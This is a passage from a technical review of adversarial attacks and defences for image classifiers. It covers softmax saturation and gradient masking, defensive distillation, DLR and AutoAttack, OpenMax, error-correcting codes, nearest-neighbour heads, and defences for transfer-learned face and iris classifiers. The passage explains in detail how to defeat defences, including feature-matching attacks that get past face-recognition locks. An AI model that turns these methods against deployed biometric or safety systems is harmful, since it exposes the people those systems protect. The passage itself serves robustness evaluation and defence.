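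Softmax also hides how abnormal an input is. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) describes crafted images with logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, beyond what any natural image produces. Softmax gives them all the same 100% confidence. An attacker can also disguise such an image as an uncertain one by raising the logits of two classes together, since two logits of 4,000 give each class 50%.

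Part of the fault lies in treating the head's weights as exactly known. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, leave the extractor alone and give the last layer's weights a normal distribution instead of fixed values. For two classes, the confidence is then approximately

sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

where m is the average logit gap and v its variance. As the features grow, m and √v grow in proportion, so the confidence levels off below 100%. In the two-person example, suppose the weight difference of 0.02 has a standard deviation of 0.02. The confidence at an activation of 50 is then 70% instead of 73%, and at 1,000 it is 83% instead of almost 100%.

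That ceiling can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, acknowledges that such networks can remain overconfident far from the data. The approximation also never changes the predicted class, so a lock that doesn't check the confidence would still open.

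## How can Softmax make a classifier look more robust than it is?

Softmax can produce nearly 100% confidence on ordinary pictures as well as strange ones, which makes robustness harder to measure. Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and this gradient shrinks towards zero as confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Once the computer rounds it to zero, the attack stops working, even if a tiny change to the picture would change the classifier's answer. This is a form of gradient masking.

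### A gradient that rounds to zero

For a picture of class k, the cross-entropy loss is L = −zₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum, which is pᵢ. The term −zₖ contributes −1 for the correct class only. Therefore

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others (a one-hot label). For the cat picture with 70.5% for cat, 25.9% for dog and 3.5% for bird, the gradient is −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035. To raise the loss, an attacker lowers the cat logit and raises the others, mainly dog.

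The attacker then multiplies each entry by the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixels. Because the probabilities add up to one, the result is

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠k} pᵢ (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓzₖ)

Every term contains the probability of a wrong class. With two classes, if the correct class's logit is higher by m, that probability is 1/(1 + exp(m)), or roughly exp(−m) when m is large.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient does not weaken them, but rounding does. The table shows the results of a straightforward 32-bit calculation.

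| Lead of the correct class | Exact size of both entries | Computed for the correct class | Computed for the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 4.5×10⁻⁵ | −4.5×10⁻⁵ | 4.5×10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 2.1×10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1×10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7×10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

The correct class's gradient entry becomes zero first because 32-bit numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that adding a value below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 still gives 1. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, pₖ is therefore exactly 1. The attack can still use the gradient to raise the wrong logit, but not to lower the correct one.

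The wrong class's entry stays nonzero until exp(−m) is smaller than the smallest number the computer can store. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) puts this point at a lead of 103.3 for 32-bit numbers, 744.4 for 64-bit numbers and 16.6 for 16-bit numbers. Some software treats the smallest 32-bit numbers as zero, so the gradient vanishes once the lead reaches about 87.

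In the earlier two-class example, multiplying all the head's weights by 60 raises class A's lead from 2 to 120, but a feature shift just longer than 1.41 still changes the answer. The computed gradient is now exactly zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point, and a tester would record the picture as robust.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to benefit from this effect came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a version of Softmax with a temperature, T:

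pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature spreads the probabilities more evenly. The builder trains a network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training picture. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. The builder then sets the temperature back to 1 for actual use.

Papernot and colleagues tested this with an attack that changes up to 112 pixels per picture, each by a large amount. With T at 100, the attack's targeted success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

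Papernot et al. attributed the gain in robustness from defensive distillation to a smoother network. Their derivation shows that, for fixed logits, raising the Softmax temperature T makes the outputs less sensitive to the pixels, and they expected this to persist after T returned to 1. But training changes the logits. To give one of two classes a probability of 99%, a network needs a logit lead of 4.6 at T = 1 and 460 at T = 100. When T returns to 1, a lead of 460 leaves the other class with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

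Papernot and colleagues found that the distilled network's average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 pictures for the ordinary network. They took the small gradients as evidence of robustness, but they were computing with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸.

### How the defence failed

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the logits of two MNIST networks. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. They then divided the logits by 100 before applying Softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of pictures against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against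 the ordinary one. Distillation clearly did not help, though these results do not prove that it made the network less robust, because the attack had been adapted to distilled networks.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoids Softmax altogether. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

together with the size of the change. The inner difference is positive while another class leads the target and zero at a tie. Its gradient is simply the difference between two logit gradients, with no probability to shrink it. As before, κ is the lead at which the search stops.

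With this loss, the attack reached the intended class on every image, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation may have added a little real robustness. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the largest pixel change the attack needed rose from about 3 steps to about 6 on the 0–255 scale, still under the common limit of 8. Raising the temperature had steadily defeated the older attack, but between 1 and 100 it had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the average change this attack needed on MNIST.

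Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They crafted images on an ordinary network, setting κ to 40 so that the wrong class led by a wide margin, and nearly all of them fooled the distilled network. Fooling a second ordinary network required a κ of only 20.

Vanishing gradients do not explain every failed attack, however. FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the logits were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. An attack on the logits can also fail if it treats them all as equally important. The original few-pixel attack used logits and would reject a useful change if it also raised an irrelevant class's logit from −100 to −80.

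### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The difference between two logits still depends on their scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt that loss too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore divide it by another difference. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) for a picture of class y is

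DLR = − (z_y − maxᵢ≠_y zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

where z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive number multiplies both differences by it, and the number cancels.

The cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and −1 give a DLR of −(2 − 1)/(2 − (−1)), or −1/3. Multiplying the logits by 200 gives 400, 200 and −200, which leaves the DLR at −1/3 but makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. The DLR is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong, so the attacker tries to raise it.

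Croce and Hein built the DLR into AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the DLR. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square, needs no gradients and uses up to 5,000 queries per picture. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

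Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case. The table shows four CIFAR-10 models, attacked with perturbation budgets of about 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under PGD with cross-entropy | Under PGD with DLR | Reported by its designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
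| The same defence, trained on attacked pictures | 80.9% | 57.1% | 43.5% | 55.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 43.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 47.0% |

The model in the first row comes from *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which replaced cross-entropy in training with a loss that pulls each class's features towards a preset centre. A tester using only the cross-entropy attack would have concluded that the model was almost immune. Even the Square attack, which uses no gradients, cut its accuracy to 35.8%.

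Pang and colleagues wrote that their method withstood strong adaptive attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the original evaluation as relying on standard attacks. The paper found that the model's largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200, much as in a distilled network. Adding a constant to the logits made the attacks succeed more often, which points to a numerical fault because the change should have no effect mathematically. The paper recommends suspecting the cross-entropy attack whenever a defence changes the training loss.

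The scale of the logits clearly weakened ordinary PGD against Atzmon and colleagues' model. Almost every entry of the model's gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. Atzmon and colleagues had evidently used a suitable attack, since the figure they reported was close to the DLR result.

Such collapses are rare. Over 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.0% under the cross-entropy version of the new PGD and 48.5% under the DLR version. But in the worst case, the cross-entropy version left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best attack in the set did, while the targeted DLR version was never more than 12 points behind the best attack.

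### The same failure without a defence

Undefended classifiers can have this problem too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in an oval on a ballot. They attacked 500 filled and 500 empty ovals with the same self-adjusting PGD, using either cross-entropy or the difference between the two logits as the loss. The table shows the accuracy of a small ResNet under attack.

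| Training pictures | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy results cannot be right. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole picture, so no classifier should keep any accuracy at that budget. A larger budget should also never help the classifier, yet its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 64.7%.

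Mahmood and colleagues traced the fault to the classification head. One filled oval had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a lead of about 98, and its gradient was exactly zero. A similar mark with a lead of about 37 had a usable gradient. Starting PGD from a random point did not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient could still be zero after the first step.

The gradients of the network trained on clear marks also vanished, but that network really did withstand small perturbations, as its 99.5% score under the better attack shows. A zero gradient means that the test has failed, so the result can't be used to judge whether the classifier is weak.

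### Testing a transfer-learned classifier

In a classifier with a single-layer head, the gradient that reaches the feature vector is Wᵀ(p − y). If p − y rounds to zero, no gradient reaches the extractor, however vulnerable it is. A builder can cause this by accident when a frozen extractor separates the training classes perfectly, because larger weights in W then always lower the loss. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) notes that logits keep growing under cross-entropy training. The risk is probably greatest for easy tasks and long training, though the ballot classifiers are only indirect evidence.

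A tester can detect the problem before running a full attack by counting the zero entries in the gradient and checking the gaps between logits. The simplest fix is to divide the logits by a constant, called the temperature, when computing the attack's loss, which leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. ScaledPGD, the attack used in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, does this to limit the largest difference between logits to 20. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same false robustness in text classifiers and recommend trying several temperatures in every evaluation.

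The tester should also attack the logits directly. The DLR loss does this, but it needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. For a two-class classifier, such as one that separates ants from bees or real pictures from generated ones, the obvious substitute is the plain logit difference that Mahmood and colleagues used.

Attacks on the feature vector, such as feature matching, bypass the head, so they are unaffected by a saturated Softmax and provide an independent check. If a grey-box attack of this kind does more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box result overstates the network's robustness, as it did for the fine-tuned digit network in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. Saturation may have been the cause there, but the experiment did not test for it.

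Raising the budget is another easy check, as the ballot results show. *Keep It Real* (2025), which examines defences based on image compression, also replaces the gradient with random noise. If the attack works about as well with noise, the gradient provided no useful information.

Some defences resist the DLR attack for reasons unrelated to Softmax. One model that Croce and Hein tested had outputs that jumped as the picture changed, so its gradients were unreliable for guiding an attack. Its accuracy was 32.3% under the DLR attack but 20.4% under the Square attack, which uses no gradients, so a test should include at least one attack of this kind.

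*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a 2019 checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, varied attacks and proof that each attack has converged, and it uses AutoAttack to meet these requirements. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, an established method of training on attacked images, can mask gradients with certain batch sizes and learning rates. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports that its own defence, which hides parts of the input, strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy left under PGD with the DLR loss. Adding terms to the training loss that stabilise the logits improved the DLR result but lowered accuracy somewhat under the cross-entropy attacks.

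## Does replacing or guarding the Softmax layer stop the attacks?

Some replacement heads stop the single-neuron attack completely, because the attack produces feature vectors unlike those of any real picture. But a head that receives only the feature vector cannot reject an adversarial picture whose features match those of a genuine one. Heads meant to resist faint perturbations have also performed poorly against attacks designed specifically for them.

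### A class for "none of these people"

The simplest change to a face-recognition lock is to add a class for everyone who is not enrolled. Rezaei and Liu kept Softmax and trained such a reject class on photographs of other people. The lock then accepted none of the unaltered photographs of strangers, while one that relied on a 99% confidence threshold had accepted 12.60%. However, the strangers' photographs came from the same collection as the reject class's training photographs, so the lock might be less reliable with other faces.

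The reject class did little against the single-neuron attack, which still succeeded with 78.24% of the crafted pictures. This class catches a crafted picture only if its weight on the chosen neuron is the largest. It caught 22% of the crafted pictures, compared with the 17% expected if all six classes (five people and the reject class) were equally likely to have the largest weight.

Rezaei and Liu also varied the number of training pictures for the reject class. The lowest attack success rate they reached was 41.40%, but clean accuracy was then 87.72%, compared with an average of 99.12% for five-person classifiers without a reject class. Adding training pictures probably makes the reject class the top output for more neurons, but also makes the classifier reject more photographs of enrolled people.

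### Modelling the features of known people

The extreme value machine replaces the weighted sums with a statistical model of the feature vectors. It can reject a picture whose features lie far from those of all the training pictures, as the crafted pictures' features do. In Rezaei and Liu's test, it stopped every crafted picture, but its accuracy on clean pictures was 95.60%, somewhat lower than with Softmax.

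It also accepted 7.38% of random strangers' faces. At that rate, an intruder who tried photographs of ten different strangers would get in about 54% of the time. A lock that opened only when both the reject class and the extreme value machine accepted a face might do better, since the two failed on different kinds of images. But it would also reject any enrolled person whom either one rejected. Rezaei and Liu do not report testing the combination.

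Strangers' faces are hard to reject because they resemble the known ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, address this problem by requiring enough evidence for the predicted class, not just a high score, before accepting a picture. They report far fewer confident false acceptances on datasets that include birds and aircraft.

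Weighted sums can hide signs that a picture is unfamiliar, because an unusual feature has almost no effect on a logit if its weight is close to zero. *COSTARR* (2025) therefore combines the original features with their weighted versions and compares the result with the average for each class. It outperformed earlier methods at classifying known pictures while rejecting unknown ones. Both methods are designed for naturally unfamiliar pictures, so these results do not measure how well they would resist an attacker.

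### Refusing extreme activations

Rezaei and Liu suggest a simpler check that rejects any image with a feature value above about 50, just over the highest value they saw in ordinary faces. The attacker then has to aim for an activation of 50 instead of 1,000, which makes the attack much weaker. The size of this effect is unclear because the paper's percentages are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake.

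| Activation the attacker aims for | Success rate as printed | Success rate if the figure is a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0007% | 0.07% |
| 100 | 0.058% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 0.27% | 27% |

VGG-Face has 4,096 neurons to try, so a single success would give a success rate of 0.024%. A rate of 0.0007% is therefore impossible for one classifier, although an average over many could be that low. The paper also writes a confidence of 0.99 as "0.99%".

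The 87.82% success rate at an activation of 1,000 supports the same reading. In a rough model with two classes, where the differences between their weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, that rate implies success rates of about 45% at 200, 13% at 100 and 0.25% at 50. These results are much closer to the last column than to the printed percentages.

A limit of 50 stops this attack almost completely under either interpretation, but a looser limit of 200 may let through more than a quarter of the crafted pictures. Rezaei and Liu warn that a strict limit could reject many genuine faces, but they give no false-alarm rate. They also did not test an attacker who raises several neurons to ordinary levels instead of one to an extreme level.

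### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed OpenMax to give a classifier an "unknown" class without training it on unknown pictures. OpenMax relies on typical patterns in the logits. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and large fish, but not for a baseball.

The builder first averages the logits of each class's correctly classified training pictures to get a class mean. The builder then measures how far these pictures lie from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (the 20 largest in Bendale and Boult's tests). For a new picture at distance d from the mean of class i, the fitted curve gives

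Wᵢ = 1 − exp(−((d − τᵢ)/λᵢ)^κᵢ)

where τᵢ, λᵢ and κᵢ come from the fit. Wᵢ is near zero for a typical picture of the class and approaches one far from the mean.

OpenMax then takes the ten classes with the highest logits and moves part of each logit to the unknown class. For the class at rank r, the share it moves is

(10 − r)/10 · Wᵢ

Finally, it applies Softmax to all the classes, including the unknown one. The classifier refuses the picture if the unknown class wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold. (The printed algorithm has the exponential term where Wᵢ should be, which would weaken the unknown class as the distance grew. The paper's text describes the version given here.)

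For example, suppose a picture has a logit of 20 for its top class and 0 for each of the other 999, and W for the top class is 0.8. OpenMax moves 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the 20 points. The top class keeps 5.6 and the unknown class gets 14.4, which gives the unknown class more than 99.9% of the probability.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a pretrained AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures, 15,000 pictures from unfamiliar categories and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more of these 80,000 pictures correctly than plain Softmax, and 3,450 more than Softmax with the best confidence threshold.

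Bendale and Boult did not test adversarial perturbations, and they acknowledged that OpenMax would miss an attack that made a hammerhead look like a similar class, such as a great white shark. They expected more distant classes to be harder to imitate, because the attacker would also have to get the relative scores of the 999 other classes right.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, found that an attacker can do this easily. They altered 12 pictures, aiming each at about 1,000 classes in turn. The first version of the attack tried to produce a logit of 100 for the intended class and −100 for all the others. The second version aimed for the class mean that OpenMax uses. The table shows the range of success rates over the 12 pictures.

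| Head | Aiming for an extreme class score | Aiming for the class mean |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.0–100% | 95.0–100% |
| OpenMax | 64.5–91.0% | 94.7–100% |

OpenMax hindered only the attack designed without regard to how OpenMax works. When the attack targeted class means, the altered images also looked about as similar to the originals with an OpenMax head as with a Softmax head.

Rozsa and colleagues left out OpenMax's confidence threshold, which might have caught some of these pictures. For instance, the classifier mistook a stingray for a goldfish with only 28.9% confidence. But their attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and continuing towards the class mean would probably have raised the confidence.

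### Fixed class centres

Pang and colleagues changed the training of the whole network as well as its head. They chose one fixed centre μ for each class, with all the centres spread as far apart as possible, and trained the network to minimise

½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²

where y is the correct class. The classifier picks the nearest centre. Cross-entropy can scatter the features widely, whereas this loss packs each class tightly around its centre. Pang and colleagues expected the denser clusters to make the classifier more robust.

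Picking the nearest centre does not by itself create a new kind of boundary. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖f − μᵢ‖² = ‖f‖² − 2 μᵢ · f + ‖μᵢ‖²

In the squared distance ‖f − μᵢ‖², the term ‖f‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest centre is the one with the largest μᵢ · f − ½‖μᵢ‖². This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, the same form as the scores fed into Softmax, with weights μᵢ and constant −½‖μᵢ‖². Any added robustness therefore has to come from retraining the features or from rejecting images whose features are far from every centre.

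Ordinary training can lead to a similar arrangement. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) describes how the features gather around evenly spread class means until the usual head picks the class with the nearest mean. A frozen extractor cannot rearrange its features this way, so a builder who replaces only the head should not expect the benefits that Pang and colleagues hoped for.

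Even with retraining, the benefits largely disappeared under a better attack. Pang and colleagues reported 24.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, compared with 3.6% for cross-entropy training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reduced the 24.8% to under 0.5% with nearly the same budget, by moving the image's features directly towards the centre of each wrong class in turn. This is in effect feature matching with a class centre as the target.

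Softmax saturation was only part of the problem, since dividing the logits by a constant lowered accuracy from 24% to just 18%. Pang and colleagues had also tried moving features towards a wrong centre, but the network kept 26.6% accuracy in their test. The later attack may have done better mainly because it tried all nine wrong classes and counted as a success if any one of them worked.

### Error-correcting codes

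Another kind of head gives each class a string of zeros and ones, called a codeword, and uses a separate classifier to predict each bit. It then chooses the class whose codeword differs from the predicted bits in the fewest places. Suppose "cat" is 00000, "dog" is 11100 and "bird" is 00111. If an attack on a cat picture flips the second bit, the predicted bits are 01000, which is still closest to "cat".

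This corrects isolated errors, but an attacker can flip several chosen bits with one perturbation. In the example, flipping the first two bits gives 11000, which is closest to "dog".

Verma and Swami's version of this defence reportedly kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. It also seemed to keep nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which cannot be real robustness. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey, so accuracy should fall to about 10%.

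*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* traced the fault to a chain of sigmoids, logarithms and Softmax that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the sigmoids and the first logarithm, and attacking the difference between class scores, cut accuracy to below 20% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points cut it to below 5%.

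In *Contrastive ECOC*, Chou and Chen (2025) learn the codewords from data instead of choosing them by hand or at random. The most robust of their three methods kept 14.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 0% for a standard network, and its clean accuracy was about two points lower. On traffic signs it kept 12.96% under PGD, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 57.85%. They tested only FGSM and PGD and did not state the perturbation budget. An attack designed for the codewords might lower these figures considerably, as one did for Verma and Swami's defence.

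### Comparing a picture with its neighbours

At every layer of the network, Papernot and McDaniel's *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) finds the training pictures whose outputs are most similar to those of the picture being classified, and counts their labels as votes. It also calculates a credibility score from how strongly these neighbours agree. To fool this method, an altered picture would have to resemble the wrong class at several depths. The paper's own feature-matching attack on the first layer had little success.

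Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, noticed that an attacker only has to give the input enough neighbours from the wrong class, which is a looser requirement than copying one picture's features. A neighbour's vote either counts or does not, which gives no useful gradient, so they replaced the cut-off with a smooth sigmoid of the distance. At a perturbation budget of 0.2 on MNIST, their attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%, while matching first-layer features reduced it only to 88.91%. They could not use the credibility score to reject the altered digits without also rejecting many genuine ones.

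Sitawarin and Wagner improved the attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) and measured how large a change it needed. The table shows the average Euclidean size of the change for MNIST digits.

| Classifier | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.40 |
| Nearest neighbours, last layer before the head | 1.52 |
| Nearest neighbours, all layers | 1.75 |
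| Network trained on attacked pictures | 2.83 |

Replacing only the head raised the change required for an attack by about 9%. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) likewise reports that the method becomes much less robust at deeper layers, and concludes that the features must be made robust first.

The credibility score did better in the 2020 tests. To get about 98% or more of the neighbours from the wrong class, the attack needed an average change of 3.39, which people could clearly see. Sitawarin and Wagner caution that a better attack might need a smaller change. The tests also used digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

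### Dummy classes

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a more recent defence that doubles the last layer, giving every class a "dummy" twin. During training, the network learns to assign attacked pictures to the twin of their correct class. The classifier then converts any twin it predicts back to the real class, so it never rejects a picture.

Standard attacks make this design look more robust than it is because they only aim to raise another class's logit above the correct one's. If an attack lowers the "cat" logit from 8 to 3 but raises its twin's to 6, the attack seems to have worked, but the classifier still outputs "cat". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lowers both logits at once, which reduced the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52% with perturbations of up to 8/255.

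The remaining 29.52% accuracy is weak evidence that dummy classes help, because the network was also trained on attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network was trained on attacked pictures without dummy classes and kept about 44% accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests, although the networks and attacks differed.

### Which attacks a new head can catch

If feature matching gives an attack image exactly the same features as a genuine picture, any fixed head that uses only those features must give both images the same output. This applies to a reject class, an activation limit, OpenMax and an extreme value machine.

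*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* includes a practical test of this limit. The defence placed a complex new classifier on features from a pretrained VGG network and added a detector that rejected images with unusual class probabilities. Ordinary attacks had failed to reduce its CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero, even with perturbations of 25/255. An attack that altered each image to match the VGG features of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time at 8/255. A grey-box attacker could run this attack because it needs only the extractor and the other image.

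A head that rejects distant features can still require the attacker to match the target more closely. Suppose the lock accepts any features within a radius r of an employee's average, and the target photograph's features are at a distance d from that average. By the triangle inequality, the lock accepts every picture whose features are within r − d of the photograph's. In the earlier two-feature example, the target was at (1, 3) and the attacker had to get within 1.41 of it. If the average is (1, 3.5) and r is 1, the attacker has to get within 0.5 of the target to be sure of acceptance.

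Sabour and colleagues' attack reduced the distance to 12% of its original value on average. The same reduction here would give a distance of 0.34, which is small enough to count as a match. A smaller radius would prevent such a match but would also reject more genuine photographs.

Checking earlier layers avoids the exact-match argument, because two pictures can match at the last layer and differ at earlier ones. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors checks earlier layers, but when it checked all the layers, the change that Sitawarin and Wagner's attack needed rose only from 1.52 to 1.75.

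A new head is therefore most useful against attacks that produce abnormal features. The table's judgements on zero-feature pictures and undirected pushes are inferences from how the attacks work, not test results.

| Attack | Features of the altered picture | Can a new head catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron attack | One extremely large value | Yes, with an extreme value machine or a strict activation limit |
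| Fooling images | Often an unusual pattern | Often, unless the attacker also imitates a class mean |
| Zero-feature fingerprint | All close to zero | Probably, if zero is far from every class |
| Undirected push | Away from the original, with no set destination | Only if they land far from every class |
| Close feature match | Nearly those of a genuine picture | No, unless the head would also refuse the genuine picture |

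Detecting an attack is also less useful in some settings than in others. A face-recognition door lock can safely reject a suspicious image and require a key. But if a car's classifier gives no label to an altered stop sign, the car still has no signal to stop, so an attacker who only wants to prevent a correct answer has succeeded.

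## Which defences work when the attacker knows only the pretrained model?

Several defences make it much harder for a grey-box attacker to force a particular wrong label. Fewer prevent wrong answers in general, and designers have seldom tested these defences against an attacker who knows about them. Besides using Renofeation and new heads, builders can alter the input image, the extractor's features or the number of networks that vote on the answer.

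### Deleting random pixels

Feature matching depends on small, exact changes to a picture, so Wang and colleagues tried to disrupt those changes by deleting a random share of the pixels before classification. Their classifier does this three times and gives the majority answer, or a random one if all three differ.

Deleting about 40% of the pixels reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on the face classifier from 92.6% to 30.3%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded in 92.47% of cases, so the deletions usually kept an altered picture from getting the target's label but rarely restored the right one. On the iris classifier, deleting just 2% of the pixels nearly halved clean accuracy, and targeted attacks still succeeded in 55.5% of cases.

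A builder can add this defence to a finished classifier without retraining it. But an attacker can also delete random pixels while crafting the picture, to look for changes that work whichever pixels are missing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this countermeasure but do not report testing it.

### Moving the features away from the public ones

Their second defence retrains the whole network so that its features differ from the public ones. The builder starts from the finished classifier and solves

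minimise cross-entropy subject to Σₓ ‖ |Wₛ| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖ > D

Here T_K(x) is the output of layer K in the public model, S_K(x) is the output of the same layer in the retrained model, and the sum runs over the training images. For each neuron, |Wₛ| contains the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry, so a difference counts more in a neuron with more influence on the next layer. The builder raises the threshold D as long as clean accuracy stays acceptable.

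| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Faces, retrained | 95.69% | 30.87% | 91.45% |
| Irises, original | 88.27% | 100% | 100% |
| Irises, retrained | 91.0% | 12.6% | 94.83% |

Elsewhere the paper gives a 95.9% success rate for targeted attacks on the original iris classifier. The retrained classifiers resist impersonation much better, but an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition would still succeed more than 90% of the time.

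A uniform shift of every picture's features would satisfy the constraint without protecting the classifier. The zero-feature test suggests that the retrained classifiers did not satisfy it this way. If the head's constants had cancelled such a shift, a zero-feature picture would still give a Gini coefficient near zero. The coefficient was above 0.98 for both retrained classifiers, which also means that the test could no longer identify the pretrained model.

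Retraining the face classifier took two hours instead of a few minutes. Wang and colleagues see no clear way for an attacker to counter this defence without the builder's training pictures. As with Renofeation, an attacker could still repeat the retraining on similar pictures. How well that would work depends on whether separate retraining runs change the features in similar ways, which nobody seems to have measured.

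### Combining classifiers with different extractors

Wang and colleagues also suggest training several classifiers, each on a different pretrained model, and taking a majority vote. A picture that matches its target in one extractor may not match it in the others. They did not test this idea.

An attacker who knows or guesses the list of extractors can try to match the target in all of them at once by minimising

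Σⱼ ‖fⱼ(x′) − fⱼ(xₜ)‖

where fⱼ is the j-th extractor. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers had already broken ensembles with a joint attack of this kind, though with white-box access. All the matches have to share one perturbation budget, so each is likely to be looser than a match in a single extractor. The vote protects the classifier only if they become too loose to change most of the answers.

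### A pruned network for each pair of classes

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Misclassification Attacks in Transfer Learning*, also use a vote, but all their networks come from the same pretrained model. For K classes they train K(K − 1)/2 "distilled differentiators" (ten for five classes), each of which only tells two classes apart.

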